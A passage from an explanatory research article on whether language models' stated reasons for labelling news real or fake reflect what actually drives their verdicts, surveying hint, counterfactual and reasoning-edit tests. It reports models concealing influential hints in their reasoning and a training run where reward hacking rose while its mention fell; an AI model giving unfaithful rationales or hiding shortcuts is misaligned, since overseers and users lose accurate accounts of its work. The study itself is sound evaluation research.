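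Two-thirds of the rationales expressed at least one of the doubts Lai was looking for. A typical rationale about private life called a romance or an illness suspicious because no institution had confirmed it, though celebrities and their representatives often confirm such things in interviews. Distrust of the genre counts against a story regardless of what the story says, as does citing a sensational tone as proof of falsity.

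The percentages don't reliably represent all false positives. Lai coded the cases alone, with help from keywords, and chose half of the DeepSeek cases because the expert prompt had corrected them. The coding also covers only what the models wrote, not how they reached their verdicts.

Another of Lai's prompts offers a rough check on whether the doubt about private life produced GPT-5.2's verdicts. It included a reminder that celebrity events are often verifiable through public records, official statements and credible news sources, and that a topic is not unverifiable just because it is personal. If the doubt had caused many of the errors, the reminder should have removed some of them, but it corrected only 2 of 33 false positives and turned 8 correct verdicts into wrong ones. Either GPT-5.2 made little use of the reminder, or the doubt stated in its rationales did not decide the verdicts.

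## What makes a stated reason reliable, and how to test it

GPT-5.2's rationales alone could not show whether the doubts they expressed had caused the model's errors. A rationale can be plausible (convincing to a reader), grounded (true and supportive of the verdict) or faithful (accurate about what produced the verdict). It can have any one of these properties without the other two, so each needs its own check.

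### One headline, four rationales

Suppose a model correctly labels the invented headline "SHOCK as mayor bans ice cream vans from every street in city" as fake. Researchers find that the model labels the headline real when they rephrase it calmly, and that no other change has this effect, so they know the sensational wording decided the verdict. Suppose also that the city does restrict ice cream vans, but only outside schools. The model might give any of the following rationales.

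| Rationale | Plausible | Grounded | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The city's published rules only keep vans away from schools, so there is no citywide ban." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The mayor's office denied the report on Tuesday." (It issued no denial.) | Yes | No | No |
| "It sounds like a tabloid." | To few readers | No | Yes |
| "Serious newspapers never print the word 'shock', so the story is invented." | To some readers | No | Yes |

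The rationale about the city's rules is true and convincing enough that a professional fact-checker might have written it. But it played no part in the verdict, because the model would have accepted the same false story in calmer words. "It sounds like a tabloid" is true of the headline and accurately describes why the model rejected it, but it barely supports the verdict because tabloid stories are often true. No rationale could have all three properties here, because the verdict rests on tone, which is not a good basis for it.

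Which property matters depends on what someone wants from the rationale. A reader who wonders about the vans needs the city's rules, whether or not the model used them. An editor deciding whether the model should screen another thousand headlines learns more from "it sounds like a tabloid", because the editor can then expect the model to misjudge lurid true stories. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge believes that the explanation reflects the program's reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

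Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions does not test faithfulness either. They imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the program decided. Comparing a model's rationale with a professional fact-check can help establish that the rationale is grounded, but it does not show whether the rationale is faithful, because the fact-check describes how a person reached the verdict.

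Models that give more plausible explanations may also give more faithful ones. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between plausibility, as graded by GPT-4o, and faithfulness, with larger models generally producing better explanations, but it cautions that the sample was small. Even a strong correlation across models would not mean that the more convincing of two rationales from the same model is the more faithful one.

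### Before or after the verdict

When the verdict comes first, as in the JSON answer about the idling fine, the model can write a fitting justification whatever produced the verdict, because its training data contains many examples of how people justify such verdicts. Jacovi and Goldberg make this point about systems in which a separate component learns to write explanations from human examples. A chatbot uses one model for both the verdict and the justification, so traces of the earlier computation are available when it writes the justification, but it doesn't have to use them.

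Reasoning written before the verdict can influence the verdict, but it may have little effect, or it may leave out what shaped the verdict. Suppose the headline about the vans appears under the name of a gossip site. The name might directly make "fake" more likely, regardless of what the model writes in between. Or it might lead the model to write a more suspicious analysis, with more about missing sources, and that analysis might produce the verdict. Then the written reasoning is part of the cause, but a reader would not learn that the site's name had prompted the suspicion.

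### Changing a cue

The most direct test changes one detail and leaves everything else alone:

1. Prepare two versions of a headline that differ only in that detail, such as a word or the name of the outlet.
2. Ask for a verdict and a rationale on each version, in separate chats.
3. Pick out the pairs in which the verdict changed.
4. Check whether the rationales give the detail as a reason.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) gives examples of explanations that do and do not mention a word that changed the model's answer. The model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Inserting "exultantly" changed one answer from "neutral" to "contradiction", and the explanation mentioned the word. In another case, inserting "grayish" moved the model from 99.8 percent confidence in "neutral" to 93.8 percent confidence that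 the sentence followed, but the explanation did not mention the word.

#### Two outlet names

Suppose researchers show a model 200 headlines, once under the name of a national newspaper and once under the name of a gossip site. The verdict changes for 40 headlines, and the rationales mention the outlet for only 10 of those. The rationales for the other 30, or 75 percent of the changed verdicts, appear to omit the outlet's influence.

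But some verdicts change even when the input stays the same, as they did when Lai sent DeepSeek-V3.2 the same articles twice. So the researchers also run every headline twice under each outlet's name. If 10 verdicts change between the two runs under the newspaper's name and 14 under the gossip site's, the average is 12, which leaves about 28 of the 40 changes attributable to the outlet's name.

Nobody can tell which 28 verdicts the name changed. If all ten mentions of the name belong to those 28, the name changed 18 verdicts without being mentioned, or 64 percent. If all ten belong to the chance changes instead, the figure is 100 percent. The rerun therefore gives a range rather than a single figure that looks precise, but it also rules out chance as the explanation for all the unmentioned changes.

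The subtraction works for a simple reason. For a given headline, let *a* be the probability of the verdict "fake" under the newspaper's name and *b* the probability under the gossip site's name. Two independent answers under different names disagree with probability *a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*). Two answers under the same name disagree with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*) for the newspaper and 2*b*(1 − *b*) for the gossip site. Subtracting the average of these two from the probability for different names leaves

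(*a* − *b*)².

This is zero if the name has no effect and positive if it has any. However, squaring makes small effects look smaller. A name that raises the probability of "fake" from 0.4 to 0.6 adds only 0.04 expected changes per headline, so the method gives a low count when an outlet's name changes the probabilities of many verdicts without determining them. The estimate of 28 is also rough because it comes from only 200 headlines, and the results are compatible with anything from about 16 to 40.

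It would help to count how many verdicts changed in each direction. Chance changes should go both ways equally often, so if 34 of the 40 headlines were "real" under the newspaper's name and "fake" under the gossip site's, the name probably caused most of the changes. The researchers should also count how many rationales mention the outlet among the 160 headlines whose verdict stayed the same. If 40 do, the rate is 25 percent, the same as among the changed verdicts, and a mention doesn't help a reader tell whether the outlet affected the verdict.

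A model can reasonably consider the publisher, since reputation is evidence about whether a headline is real. The test measures only whether the rationale reveals that influence. It also covers only the cue the researchers changed, so a model that always mentions the publisher might never mention that capital letters influenced it.

#### Probabilities and other refinements

Counting changed verdicts loses information, because a verdict can change when the probability of "fake" moves from 51 to 49 percent and stay the same when it falls from 99 to 55. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) therefore compares the size of the shift in probability with whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Models were more likely to mention words that had a larger effect, and this tendency grew with model size, so their explanations were faithful to some degree. The method does not recognise synonyms,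 so an explanation that refers to "the publisher's reputation" could be counted as not mentioning the outlet's name.

In another version of the test, the model chooses the change. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes asking a model that has rejected a job applicant to edit the CV so that the model would recommend hiring them. The model then evaluates the edited CV in a new chat, where the earlier request for the opposite answer can't influence it. A model that called the ice cream headline fake for lack of official confirmation might add "council confirms". If it still called the edited headline fake in a new chat, the missing confirmation could not have been the whole reason.

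A model could pass this test by replacing the entire headline, so *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also measures how close the edit stays to the original. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) concludes that such self-generated edits are unreliable explanations. Even a small edit that succeeds shows only that the model can predict one change that affects its verdict, not that it can identify everything that produced the verdict.

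#### Labels that sway a judge

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) changed the labels shown to models that judge summaries. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters picked the better of two summaries of a document. In most tests, the two were paraphrases with the same content. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older kind of program. The researchers first showed swapped labels, then revealed the true ones. With an ordinary prompt, the models changed their choice after the reveal in 76 to 85 percent of cases. When they had to write notes quoting the evidence and then score the summaries from those notes alone, they changed it in 5 to 22 percent of cases.

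Part of that improvement probably comes from abstention, because the procedure with notes also led the models to declare far more ties. When two summaries are equivalent, the models have almost nothing but the label to choose by, so the high rates may not apply to texts of clearly different quality. The study gives no confidence intervals. Its figures for how much the explanations changed under different labels are also hard to interpret, because values of 0.75 and above on its scale would mean that two explanations of the same choice were less alike than unrelated texts usually are.

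Tapwal and colleagues treat insensitivity to labels as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. This standard differs from faithfulness, because a model that wrote "I chose this one because a language model wrote it" might be explaining its choice faithfully and would still fail their test.

### Planting a hint

In the hint test, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. For a headline, the hint could be a remark from the user, such as "my brother works at the council and says this is fake".

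This line of work goes back to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues. As Mehta (2026) recounts in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, they found that suggested answers swayed models whose step-by-step explanations never mentioned the suggestions. Anthropic extended the test to reasoning models in 2025. According to Tapwal and colleagues, these models seldom mentioned the hints they were given, even when the hints had clearly influenced their answers.

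Mehta ran a larger version in December 2025, with 11 models and multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Some imitated a tag marking the answer as verified, and others mentioned a user who was usually right. With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7 percent of 1,908 answers. GPT-5.2 mentioned it in 2 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48.5 percent. Telling the models that researchers were monitoring their reasoning made no clear difference.

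The 20.7 percent includes answers that the hint did not affect, so it does not measure faithfulness. A model that ignores a bad hint and solves the problem can give a faithful explanation without mentioning the hint. It is fairer to count only the answers that switched. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, did this and found that three small open models failed to mention the hint in at least 80 percent of cases, across three sets of questions and three kinds of hint. For two larger models, the rate fell as low as 65 percent on one set. The exact rates are doubtful, because the model used to detect mentions found only 31 percent of the mentions that people had identified.

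Asking models to disclose influences may lead them to report ones that aren't there. When Mehta instructed models to report any hints they noticed, all 1,969 answers to questions with hints were counted as acknowledging one, but so were 68.2 percent of the answers to 220 questions without hints. Some of the latter may have been truthful, because the software searched for words such as "hint" and "notice" and could have counted "I notice no hints" as a false report. If so, the perfect score on questions with hints is also weaker evidence that the models acknowledged them. A platform that asks a model to list its influences should therefore try the same request on headlines with the influence removed, and have people read some of the answers.

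### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

If a model reasons before its verdict, researchers can edit the reasoning and see whether the verdict changes. They might replace the sentence "The rules only keep vans away from schools" with "The rules ban vans from all streets" and have the model answer again from there. If the model still answers "fake", it either was not relying on that sentence or had enough other grounds for the verdict. Researchers can also remove the reasoning altogether.

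In 2023, Lanham and colleagues took an unchanged answer as a sign that the reasoning was post hoc, written to accompany an answer the model would have given anyway. By their measure, faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions what this measure captures. A capable model may know the answer to an easy question without writing out the steps, so an unchanged answer may show that the question was easy for it. The same applies to famous headlines. A model that remembers the Scarborough walrus will label the story real whatever happens to its reasoning, even if that reasoning accurately describes the memory.

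Zaman and Srivastava applied this kind of test to reasoning that had already failed the hint test. Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed more than 20 percent of the answers in many settings and 60 percent in one, so the reasoning had affected the answers even though it did not mention the hint. They also used a method that trains a model to forget one reasoning step at a time. For Llama-3.2-3B, forgetting at least one step changed the answer in at least half of the cases the method could test. Gemma-3-4B showed the opposite pattern. More of its answers changed when dots replaced the reasoning, and fewer changed when it forgot a step.

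Disagreements like this are common. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes all such tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions, and says that how to validate them is an open question.

#### Separating the two routes

A cue can influence a verdict directly or through the reasoning, and an exchange of texts can separate the two. Suppose a model judges the ice cream headline under a newspaper's name and under a gossip site's name, and writes a different analysis each time. The researchers then mix the names and analyses:

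direct effect = P(fake | gossip site's name, newspaper analysis) − P(fake | newspaper's name, newspaper analysis)

indirect effect = P(fake | newspaper's name, gossip-site analysis) − P(fake | newspaper's name, newspaper analysis)

Suppose a model's probability of answering "fake" is 0.20 when it sees a newspaper's name and the analysis it wrote when shown that name. Changing only the name raises the probability to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.10. Changing only the analysis, to the one written with the other name, raises it to 0.55, so the indirect effect is 0.35. Most of the name's influence therefore passes through the written analysis, even if neither analysis mentions an outlet.

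Zaman and Srivastava found such indirect effects for the hint about the professor in all three small models and on all three sets of questions, so the written reasoning did affect the answers. When the hint was a tag that gave away the answer, the direct effect was generally larger. This method can measure how much of a hint's influence passes through the text, but not whether a reader could work out from the text what that influence was. A user who sees one polished analysis also has no other to compare it with.

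### Deleting the cited words

When a rationale points to words in the headline, researchers can check whether those words were necessary and sufficient for the verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two measures for this, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Applied to a "fake" verdict, they could look like this:

comprehensiveness = P(fake | whole headline) − P(fake | headline without the cited words)

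sufficiency gap = P(fake | whole headline) − P(fake | cited words alone)

Suppose a model gives a headline a 0.90 probability of being fake and cites the words "SHOCK" and "every" as its rationale. If the probability falls to 0.35 when those two words are removed, comprehensiveness is the drop of 0.55, and the words were close to necessary. If the two words alone get 0.80, the sufficiency gap is 0.10, and they were nearly sufficient. A faithful rationale that cites specific words should have high comprehensiveness and a small sufficiency gap.

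The method assumes that each part of a text contributes independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg decline to endorse. In "Pope endorses wrestler", no single word is suspicious, and the doubt comes from the combination. Deleting words from a headline also tends to make it ungrammatical, and the model may react to the bad grammar. Rewriting "SHOCK as mayor bans" as "Mayor bans" avoids this problem better than just deleting "SHOCK". Many rationales also cite something that is not in the headline, such as the lack of an official announcement, so there is nothing to delete.

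Researchers can delete parts of the rationale too. In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) took step-by-step rationales about fact-checked claims, removed one step at a time, and measured how much the probability of the verdict changed. In rationales for correct verdicts, about 43 percent of the steps made the verdict less likely. But large models wrote the rationales and a smaller model supplied the probabilities, so the result measures how well each step supports the verdict for the smaller model. It cannot establish what caused the larger models' verdicts.

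### Omission and deception

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test measures omission, which critics too readily call unfaithfulness. A model reaches a verdict through an enormous number of small computations, and any paragraph explaining the verdict must leave most of them out. A rationale that omits the hint may be incomplete but still accurately describe other factors that mattered.

To support this, they had models answer the same question many times and estimated how often at least one answer in a batch of 16 would mention the hint. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, the estimate was close to 0.9. It stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models, and larger batches hardly helped with the other two kinds of hint. They conclude that models often leave out the hint for lack of space. But a model that mentioned the hint in only one answer out of eight would also reach 1 − (7/8)¹⁶,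 or 0.88. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headline usually reads one answer, and with such a model that answer would omit the hint seven times out of eight. The evidence from exchanging the reasoning texts supports their objection better, since it shows that reasoning can carry a hint's influence without naming it.

A good summary of a model's reasoning can leave out minor details, but it should keep any that changed the verdict, and those are the details researchers test. If changing the outlet's name turns a "fake" verdict into "real", a rationale that discusses only missing sources will mislead the reader about how the model would treat the next headline, whether or not the model has anything like an intention to mislead.

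These tests are not enough to show that a model intentionally left a hint out of its stated reasons. After each answer, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed any hints, and under the ordinary prompt the reply was yes 99.4 percent of the time. Mehta infers that the models had noticed the hints and chosen not to report them. But the hint was still in the conversation, and the question told the model what to look for, so a model that had not used the hint could find it then and answer yes.

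Training can also produce omissions unintentionally. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model about a small training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning and was not part of any production model. During the run, signs of reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, increased by 26 percent, while words associated with it became 61 percent less frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without this pressure, the frequency of such words stayed roughly constant.

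The run was small and did not involve news, but it suggests a risk in training models to write better rationales. If graders mark down "it sounds like a tabloid", the model may learn to stop writing the phrase while still judging by tone. Its rationales would become more plausible but less faithful, and readers could no longer tell from them that the model was relying on tone.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect that researchers will always find some case where an explanation departs from the model's reasoning, and they call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. For headlines, that could mean measuring how often a model mentions each cue when that cue changed its verdict. A model might usually mention the outlet when the outlet changed the verdict, but almost never mention tone when tone did. An editor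 who knew both rates could use the stated reasons to spot reliance on the outlet, but would have to rewrite the headlines to check for reliance on tone.

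## Whether stated reasons match what drives verdicts on news

Nobody seems to have measured those two rates on headlines. Most studies of news either collect the reasons that models give without testing what caused the verdicts, or show what influences a verdict without asking for a reason. A few studies do both, but on political statements and claims.

### Reasons for rating 2,286 news outlets

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, asked six models to rate whole news outlets as reliable or unreliable. The models, all since superseded, were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek-V3, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick. For each outlet, the models received the text of its homepage and a prompt that did not define reliability. The researchers compared the answers with NewsGuard's ratings of 2,286 English-language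 outlets, which classed 1,188 as reliable and 1,098 as unreliable.

The models recognised 85 to 97 percent of the unreliable outlets. They did worse on reliable ones. GPT-4o mini called 32 percent of them unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35 percent. Other models similarly tended to judge true claims false. Missing information may explain some of the errors on reliable outlets, because NewsGuard gives credit for things such as a corrections policy, which a homepage may not display.

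The models also had to supply three lists of keywords for each outlet: the reasons for the rating, the words on the homepage that decided it, and words that summarised the page. For reliable outlets, the reasons were mostly terms for neutrality, transparency and factual reporting. For unreliable ones, they were terms such as "misinformation", "conspiracy" and "bias". Among the deciding words they listed, "local news" was common for reliable outlets, and "trump", "biden" and "deep state" for unreliable ones. An earlier version of the study, *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), gives the top five deciding words for three of the models. "Trump" ranked first for all three when they rated an outlet unreliable, and one model's list also included "conservative".

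Many of these reasons are hard to test because they restate the rating. "Misinformation" adds little to "unreliable", and in the earlier version "unreliable" was itself one of the most common reasons for an unreliable rating. The decisive words are easier to test, since someone could delete them from the homepage and ask again. If the rating stayed the same after every mention of Trump was removed, "trump" was not necessary for that rating. Loru and colleagues did not run that test, and they describe the keywords as indirect evidence. A model asked to pick decisive words from an American political site may name Trump simply because the page mentions him so often.

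### Reliable outlets on the right

The models wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. To compare groups of equal size, Loru and colleagues drew 40 outlets at random from each combination of political leaning and NewsGuard rating, and repeated the draw 10,000 times. Repeating the draw adds no outlets, and the smallest group contains only 40, so the 10,000 draws may make its error rate look more certain than it is.

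Loru and colleagues suggest that models treat legitimate conservative journalism as suspect when it shares some vocabulary with extremist rhetoric, because that rhetoric often appears alongside misinformation in training data. They do not think the models prefer one party. Their explanation is plausible, but NewsGuard's scores could also contribute. If the reliable right-leaning outlets in the sample tend to score closer to the 60-point cut-off than the other reliable outlets, a model with a slightly stricter standard would reject more of them regardless of their politics. Comparing outlets with the same score would distinguish these explanations.

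The keywords add little evidence beyond the ratings. Right-leaning terms appeared almost only in descriptions of unreliable outlets, but the researchers calculated a keyword's leaning by averaging the political labels of the outlets it described. If the outlets that a model rejects lean right on average, the words it uses to reject them will automatically get a right-leaning score, even a neutral word such as "sensationalism".

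If political leaning influenced some of the ratings, a rationale that cited only "sensationalism" would hide that influence. The cleanest test would be to give a model two versions of a homepage that differ only in which party the stories favour, then compare its ratings and reasons.

### Rating an outlet from its web address

Loru and colleagues also gave the models only an outlet's web address. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored an F1 of 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. Labelling every outlet "reliable" would give an F1 of 0.68 for that label, so the models used real information about the outlets.

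This casts doubt on the words the model names as decisive. Suppose GPT-4o mini reads a homepage, calls the outlet unreliable and names "deep state" as the deciding phrase. If it would have given the same rating from the address alone, the phrase was not necessary. Since the page added only 0.02 to the score, this could be true of many outlets.

Two sets of ratings can have nearly the same F1 while disagreeing about hundreds of individual outlets, for example if the homepage corrects some errors and introduces others. A homepage also usually displays the outlet's name, so the models probably had the name in both tests. The result shows that the name is enough for most of the performance, but not whether a model still relies on the name when it has a page to read. Testing that requires a conflict between the two, such as a reliable outlet's stories under an unreliable outlet's name.

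### People and a model following the same steps

To compare models with people, Loru and colleagues recruited 50 Italian-speaking adults with no training in judging credibility. Each participant chose and ranked five of six listed criteria, then visited six Italian news sites and read up to two articles on each. They rated each site on their chosen criteria, then decided whether it was reliable.

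Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps through a chain of separate requests. It chose and ranked the criteria in one request, fetched the homepage and articles in two more, wrote an assessment of one criterion in each of five others, and gave its verdict in a final request based on those assessments. It could rate only 27 of the 37 sites that the participants rated, because some sites blocked automatic downloads.

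Gemini identified all the unreliable sites but rejected many reliable ones. The participants' verdicts had almost no relation to NewsGuard's, and Gemini rated 77 percent of the sites they trusted as unreliable. Gemini and the participants both nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. After that, Gemini usually put transparency about ownership in its top three, while participants rarely chose it and cared more about manipulative language and professional writing.

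The rankings are weak evidence of what drove the verdicts, since people and Gemini both made them before reading any of the sites. Someone can sincerely rank accuracy first and then trust a site because it looks professional. The researchers could run a much better test by replacing one written assessment in Gemini's chain of requests with a more favourable one and seeing whether the final verdict changes. If it hardly ever did, the assessments would have little effect on the verdicts, which might depend on the site's address instead.

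### Do models only simulate judgment?

Loru and colleagues conclude that models approximate the results of evaluation without evaluating. They call the danger "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible text takes the place of verification. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Models' ratings often match those of experts.
2. Models reach similar ratings without reading the outlet's page.
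3. Their stated reasons draw on a small stock of recurring words.
4. People, by contrast, judge by understanding the content and applying standards to it.
5. So models rely on statistical association, and their agreement with experts hides a different process.

The models do agree with experts, but unevenly, since they rejected some reliable outlets. This agreement supports the conclusion only to the extent that models can give the same answers as experts without using the same methods.

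The web-address result is weaker evidence than it seems, because an outlet's record is a legitimate ground for rating the outlet. A person can reasonably call the National Enquirer unreliable without reading today's edition. Loru and colleagues cite research showing that professional fact-checkers practise "lateral reading", checking what others say about a site instead of studying the site itself. A model that recalls an outlet's reputation is doing something similar from memory, but it cannot name its source or detect that the outlet has changed owners. It may also have memorised NewsGuard's ratings or comments on them. Relying on reputation would be a more serious fault in judging a single headline, since unreliable outlets publish many true stories.

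The models were expected to answer in keywords because the prompt asked for them. A professional rater summing up a thousand outlets in keywords would also write "sensationalism" and "conspiracy" repeatedly. Loru and colleagues point out that a few words account for most of the uses, but they also note that the same is true of ordinary language. This pattern therefore cannot be used to tell whether a model is reasoning or associating.

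The weakest step in the argument is the contrast with people. People and models both ranked factual accuracy first, yet Loru and colleagues attribute this to comprehension and analysis in people and to learned word associations in models. The rankings don't support different explanations. The participants' verdicts matched NewsGuard's no better than chance, and the researchers explain that people often rely on surface cues such as fluent writing and find repeated statements more believable. People also give reasons that did not affect their verdicts. Many people therefore simulate judgment too, if that means judging by cues and then citing standards.

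Neither a model's rating nor the keywords that come with it show that the model used the page it was given. A rating based on reputation doesn't suit someone who wants to check today's content, and neither its accuracy nor its reasons would reveal that it was based on reputation. Establishing Loru and colleagues' broader claim, that the models do no real evaluation, would require experiments that change the content and the reputation separately.

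### Changing only the outlet's name

In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested how an outlet's name affects the credibility judgments of models that read images. They made screenshots of six neutral articles, on topics such as transport and public health, and put the names of eight outlets above them. They asked the models, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" and measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average result corresponds to a 99.8 percent probability of "Yes" under The New York Times and a 1 percent probability under the National Enquirer.

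The ranking of the eight outlets largely matched the ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, another service that assesses news sites. One exception was the Daily Mail, which had a low rating but got about an 81 percent probability of "Yes". Liao and Cao also wrote well-sourced and suspicious versions of the articles. By their measure, changing the outlet mattered about 1.8 times as much as changing the quality of the evidence. Suspicious articles under a respected outlet's name still got about an 83 percent probability of "Yes".

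Liao and Cao describe this as the outlet overriding the evidence, but the question asks about the source, so a model that ignored the outlet's name would not be answering it. They accept that most of the model's trust in particular outlets is warranted. The fairer criticism is that some of it is misplaced, as with the Daily Mail.

Researchers copied part of the model's internal state from a run with one outlet's name into a run with another's, and the answer began to follow the copied state about two-thirds of the way through the network. This is stronger evidence about causes than any stated reason could provide. However, the model answered in one word, so there is no stated reason to compare with the cause.

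Liao and Cao cite work by Khan and colleagues in which twelve language models preferred certain sources even after being told to ignore the source. If that also happens with headlines, a model told to judge only the content could explain its verdict entirely in terms of content even though the outlet's name still influenced it.

Attributing a claim to well-known outlets can make a model less likely to accept it. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) measures how often models accept a claim after reading three reports of it. When the reports had different wordings, attributing them to Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News made no significant difference. When all three were identical, a Gemini Pro model accepted the claim in 50 percent of cases with the famous names and 76 percent without them. Identical text from three rival newsrooms may look suspicious, which a rationale that said only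 "several major outlets report this" would leave out.

### When the score and the explanation change together

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 political, social and health topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 100 percent and explained its rating, under ten conditions that varied the stated source. One condition gave no source, and the others attributed the statement to a person, to someone from China, France or the United States, or to a language model. This produced 192,000 ratings.

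When the statements had no source, average agreement was usually above 90 percent. Attributing them to "a person from China" lowered agreement for all four models, including by 6 points for DeepSeek Reasoner, which is Chinese. On international politics, agreement fell 24 points for DeepSeek Reasoner and 14 for Grok 2, but less than 3 for o3-mini.

The individual cases are the most direct evidence about stated reasons. DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85 percent when the statement came from "a person", and in its explanation it praised the argument as coherent. When the same statement came from "a person from China", its agreement was 0 percent, and it objected that the statement conflicted with the One-China principle. In its written reasoning, it noted that a Chinese person would be expected to accept that principle. Grok 2's agreement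 with a statement favouring universal public healthcare fell from 95 percent to 0 when the source became "a person from the USA", and in its explanation it cited a mismatch with the American system.

In these cases the model's stated reason for the lower score is close to faithful, though it is a poor reason, since a statement is no less true because its author's government disagrees with it. DeepSeek Reasoner, however, gave a statement on Taiwan 50 percent when no source was named and 0 percent when told that it had written the statement itself. Its stated reason for the zero was that the position contradicts the One-China policy. That cannot explain the change, because the position contradicted the policy just as much when the score was 50.

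Germani and Spitale chose these examples to illustrate the effect. They do not count how often an explanation mentioned the source when the source had changed the score, though their data would allow it. That count would be the closest thing yet to a full faithfulness test on material like news commentary, provided that someone also reran the models under identical conditions to measure how much scores change by chance.

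Even then, the results would carry over to headlines only in part. The models rated agreement with opinions, and most of the statements had no single correct answer. Some explanations also suggest that the models rated whether such a person would plausibly hold the view, rather than the view itself. They are less likely to interpret a real-or-fake prompt that way. But an outlet's name is better evidence about a headline than a person's nationality is about an argument, so models have more reason to use it and to mention it.

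### Stated reasons and word attribution

Another approach compares a model's explanation with a calculation of which words in the prompt influenced its answer. Pendyala and Hall (2024), in *Explaining Misinformation Detection Using Large Language Models*, did this for 150 PolitiFact claims and four models with about 7 billion parameters: Llama 2, Falcon, Mistral and Orca 2. They used three methods:

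- LIME hides random sets of words many times and fits a simple formula to the resulting changes in the answer's probability.
- SHAP estimates each word's average effect across many combinations of the other words, and the effects add up to the model's output.
- Integrated Gradients moves from a blank input to the real text in small steps and adds up how sensitive the output is to each word along the way.

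The methods often highlighted the speaker's name, along with controversial topics, large numbers and strong verbs such as "murder". When the researchers asked the models to explain their answers, the models mostly gave background on the topic and the people named in the claim, and rarely cited anything about the speaker. The speaker's name may be an influence that the rationales leave out, like the outlet's name in the ice cream example.

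The evidence on whether models' stated reasons match what drives their verdicts is weak. Pendyala and Hall read the explanations alongside the words that attribution methods highlighted, but they don't report how often the two disagreed. The methods also disagreed with one another. For Falcon, 85 percent of the total influence came from 29 percent of the words and word pieces according to LIME, but from 56 percent according to SHAP. Attribution can also only highlight text in the prompt, so if a model recalled a relevant fact and accurately gave it as its reason, no method could highlight that fact.

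The prompt words "Please" and "Choice" consistently ranked among the most influential. They appeared in every prompt, so they cannot explain why a model would treat one claim differently from another. A word can affect the probability of an answer without being what a reader would call a reason.

Pendyala and Hall are more optimistic. They infer that the models focus on the right things and lack only the facts, because the highlighted words resemble those a person would pick. The models' answers cast doubt on that inference. On the full collection, Orca chose the correct label out of six 17 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. Its precision and recall imply that it answered "True" to about 95 percent of the claims. Falcon answered "Mostly True" to about 91 percent.

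If a model gives nearly every claim the same label, the details of a particular claim can hardly have decided its label. Yet Orca's explanations were among the longest and most detailed, and they were specific to each claim's subject. This mismatch is better evidence of unfaithful explanations than the comparison with highlighted words, and finding it requires no attribution method. Anyone can run the same check on a headline prompt by counting the verdicts. A model that calls 95 percent of headlines fake and gives a different, specific reason for each is probably not reporting what decides its verdicts. However, these four models are very weak by 2026 standards, and a more accurate model would not fail so obviously.

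### Training models to give necessary and sufficient reasons

One way to try to improve a model's rationales is to train it on better ones. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues published a method for choosing these training examples. Their step-removal test showed that many steps in correct rationales made the verdict less likely. They collected about 316,000 fact-checked items and had three large Qwen models each write a step-by-step rationale for every item. They kept about 200,000 of the 948,000 rationales and used them to train small models.

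They selected rationales partly by each step's contribution in that test:

contribution of a step = log P(verdict | item, whole rationale) − log P(verdict | item, rationale without that step).

A rationale scores well for necessity if its steps contribute strongly to the verdict on average and few of them count against it. Sufficiency is how well the strongest steps support the verdict without the rest. Only about 3 percent of the correct rationales came within 1 percent of full support with their two strongest steps, and 13 percent did with four. Another score is higher for kinds of checks that contribute in several rationales for the same item.

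The formula for combining necessity with sufficiency has a surprising effect. It multiplies the necessity score by

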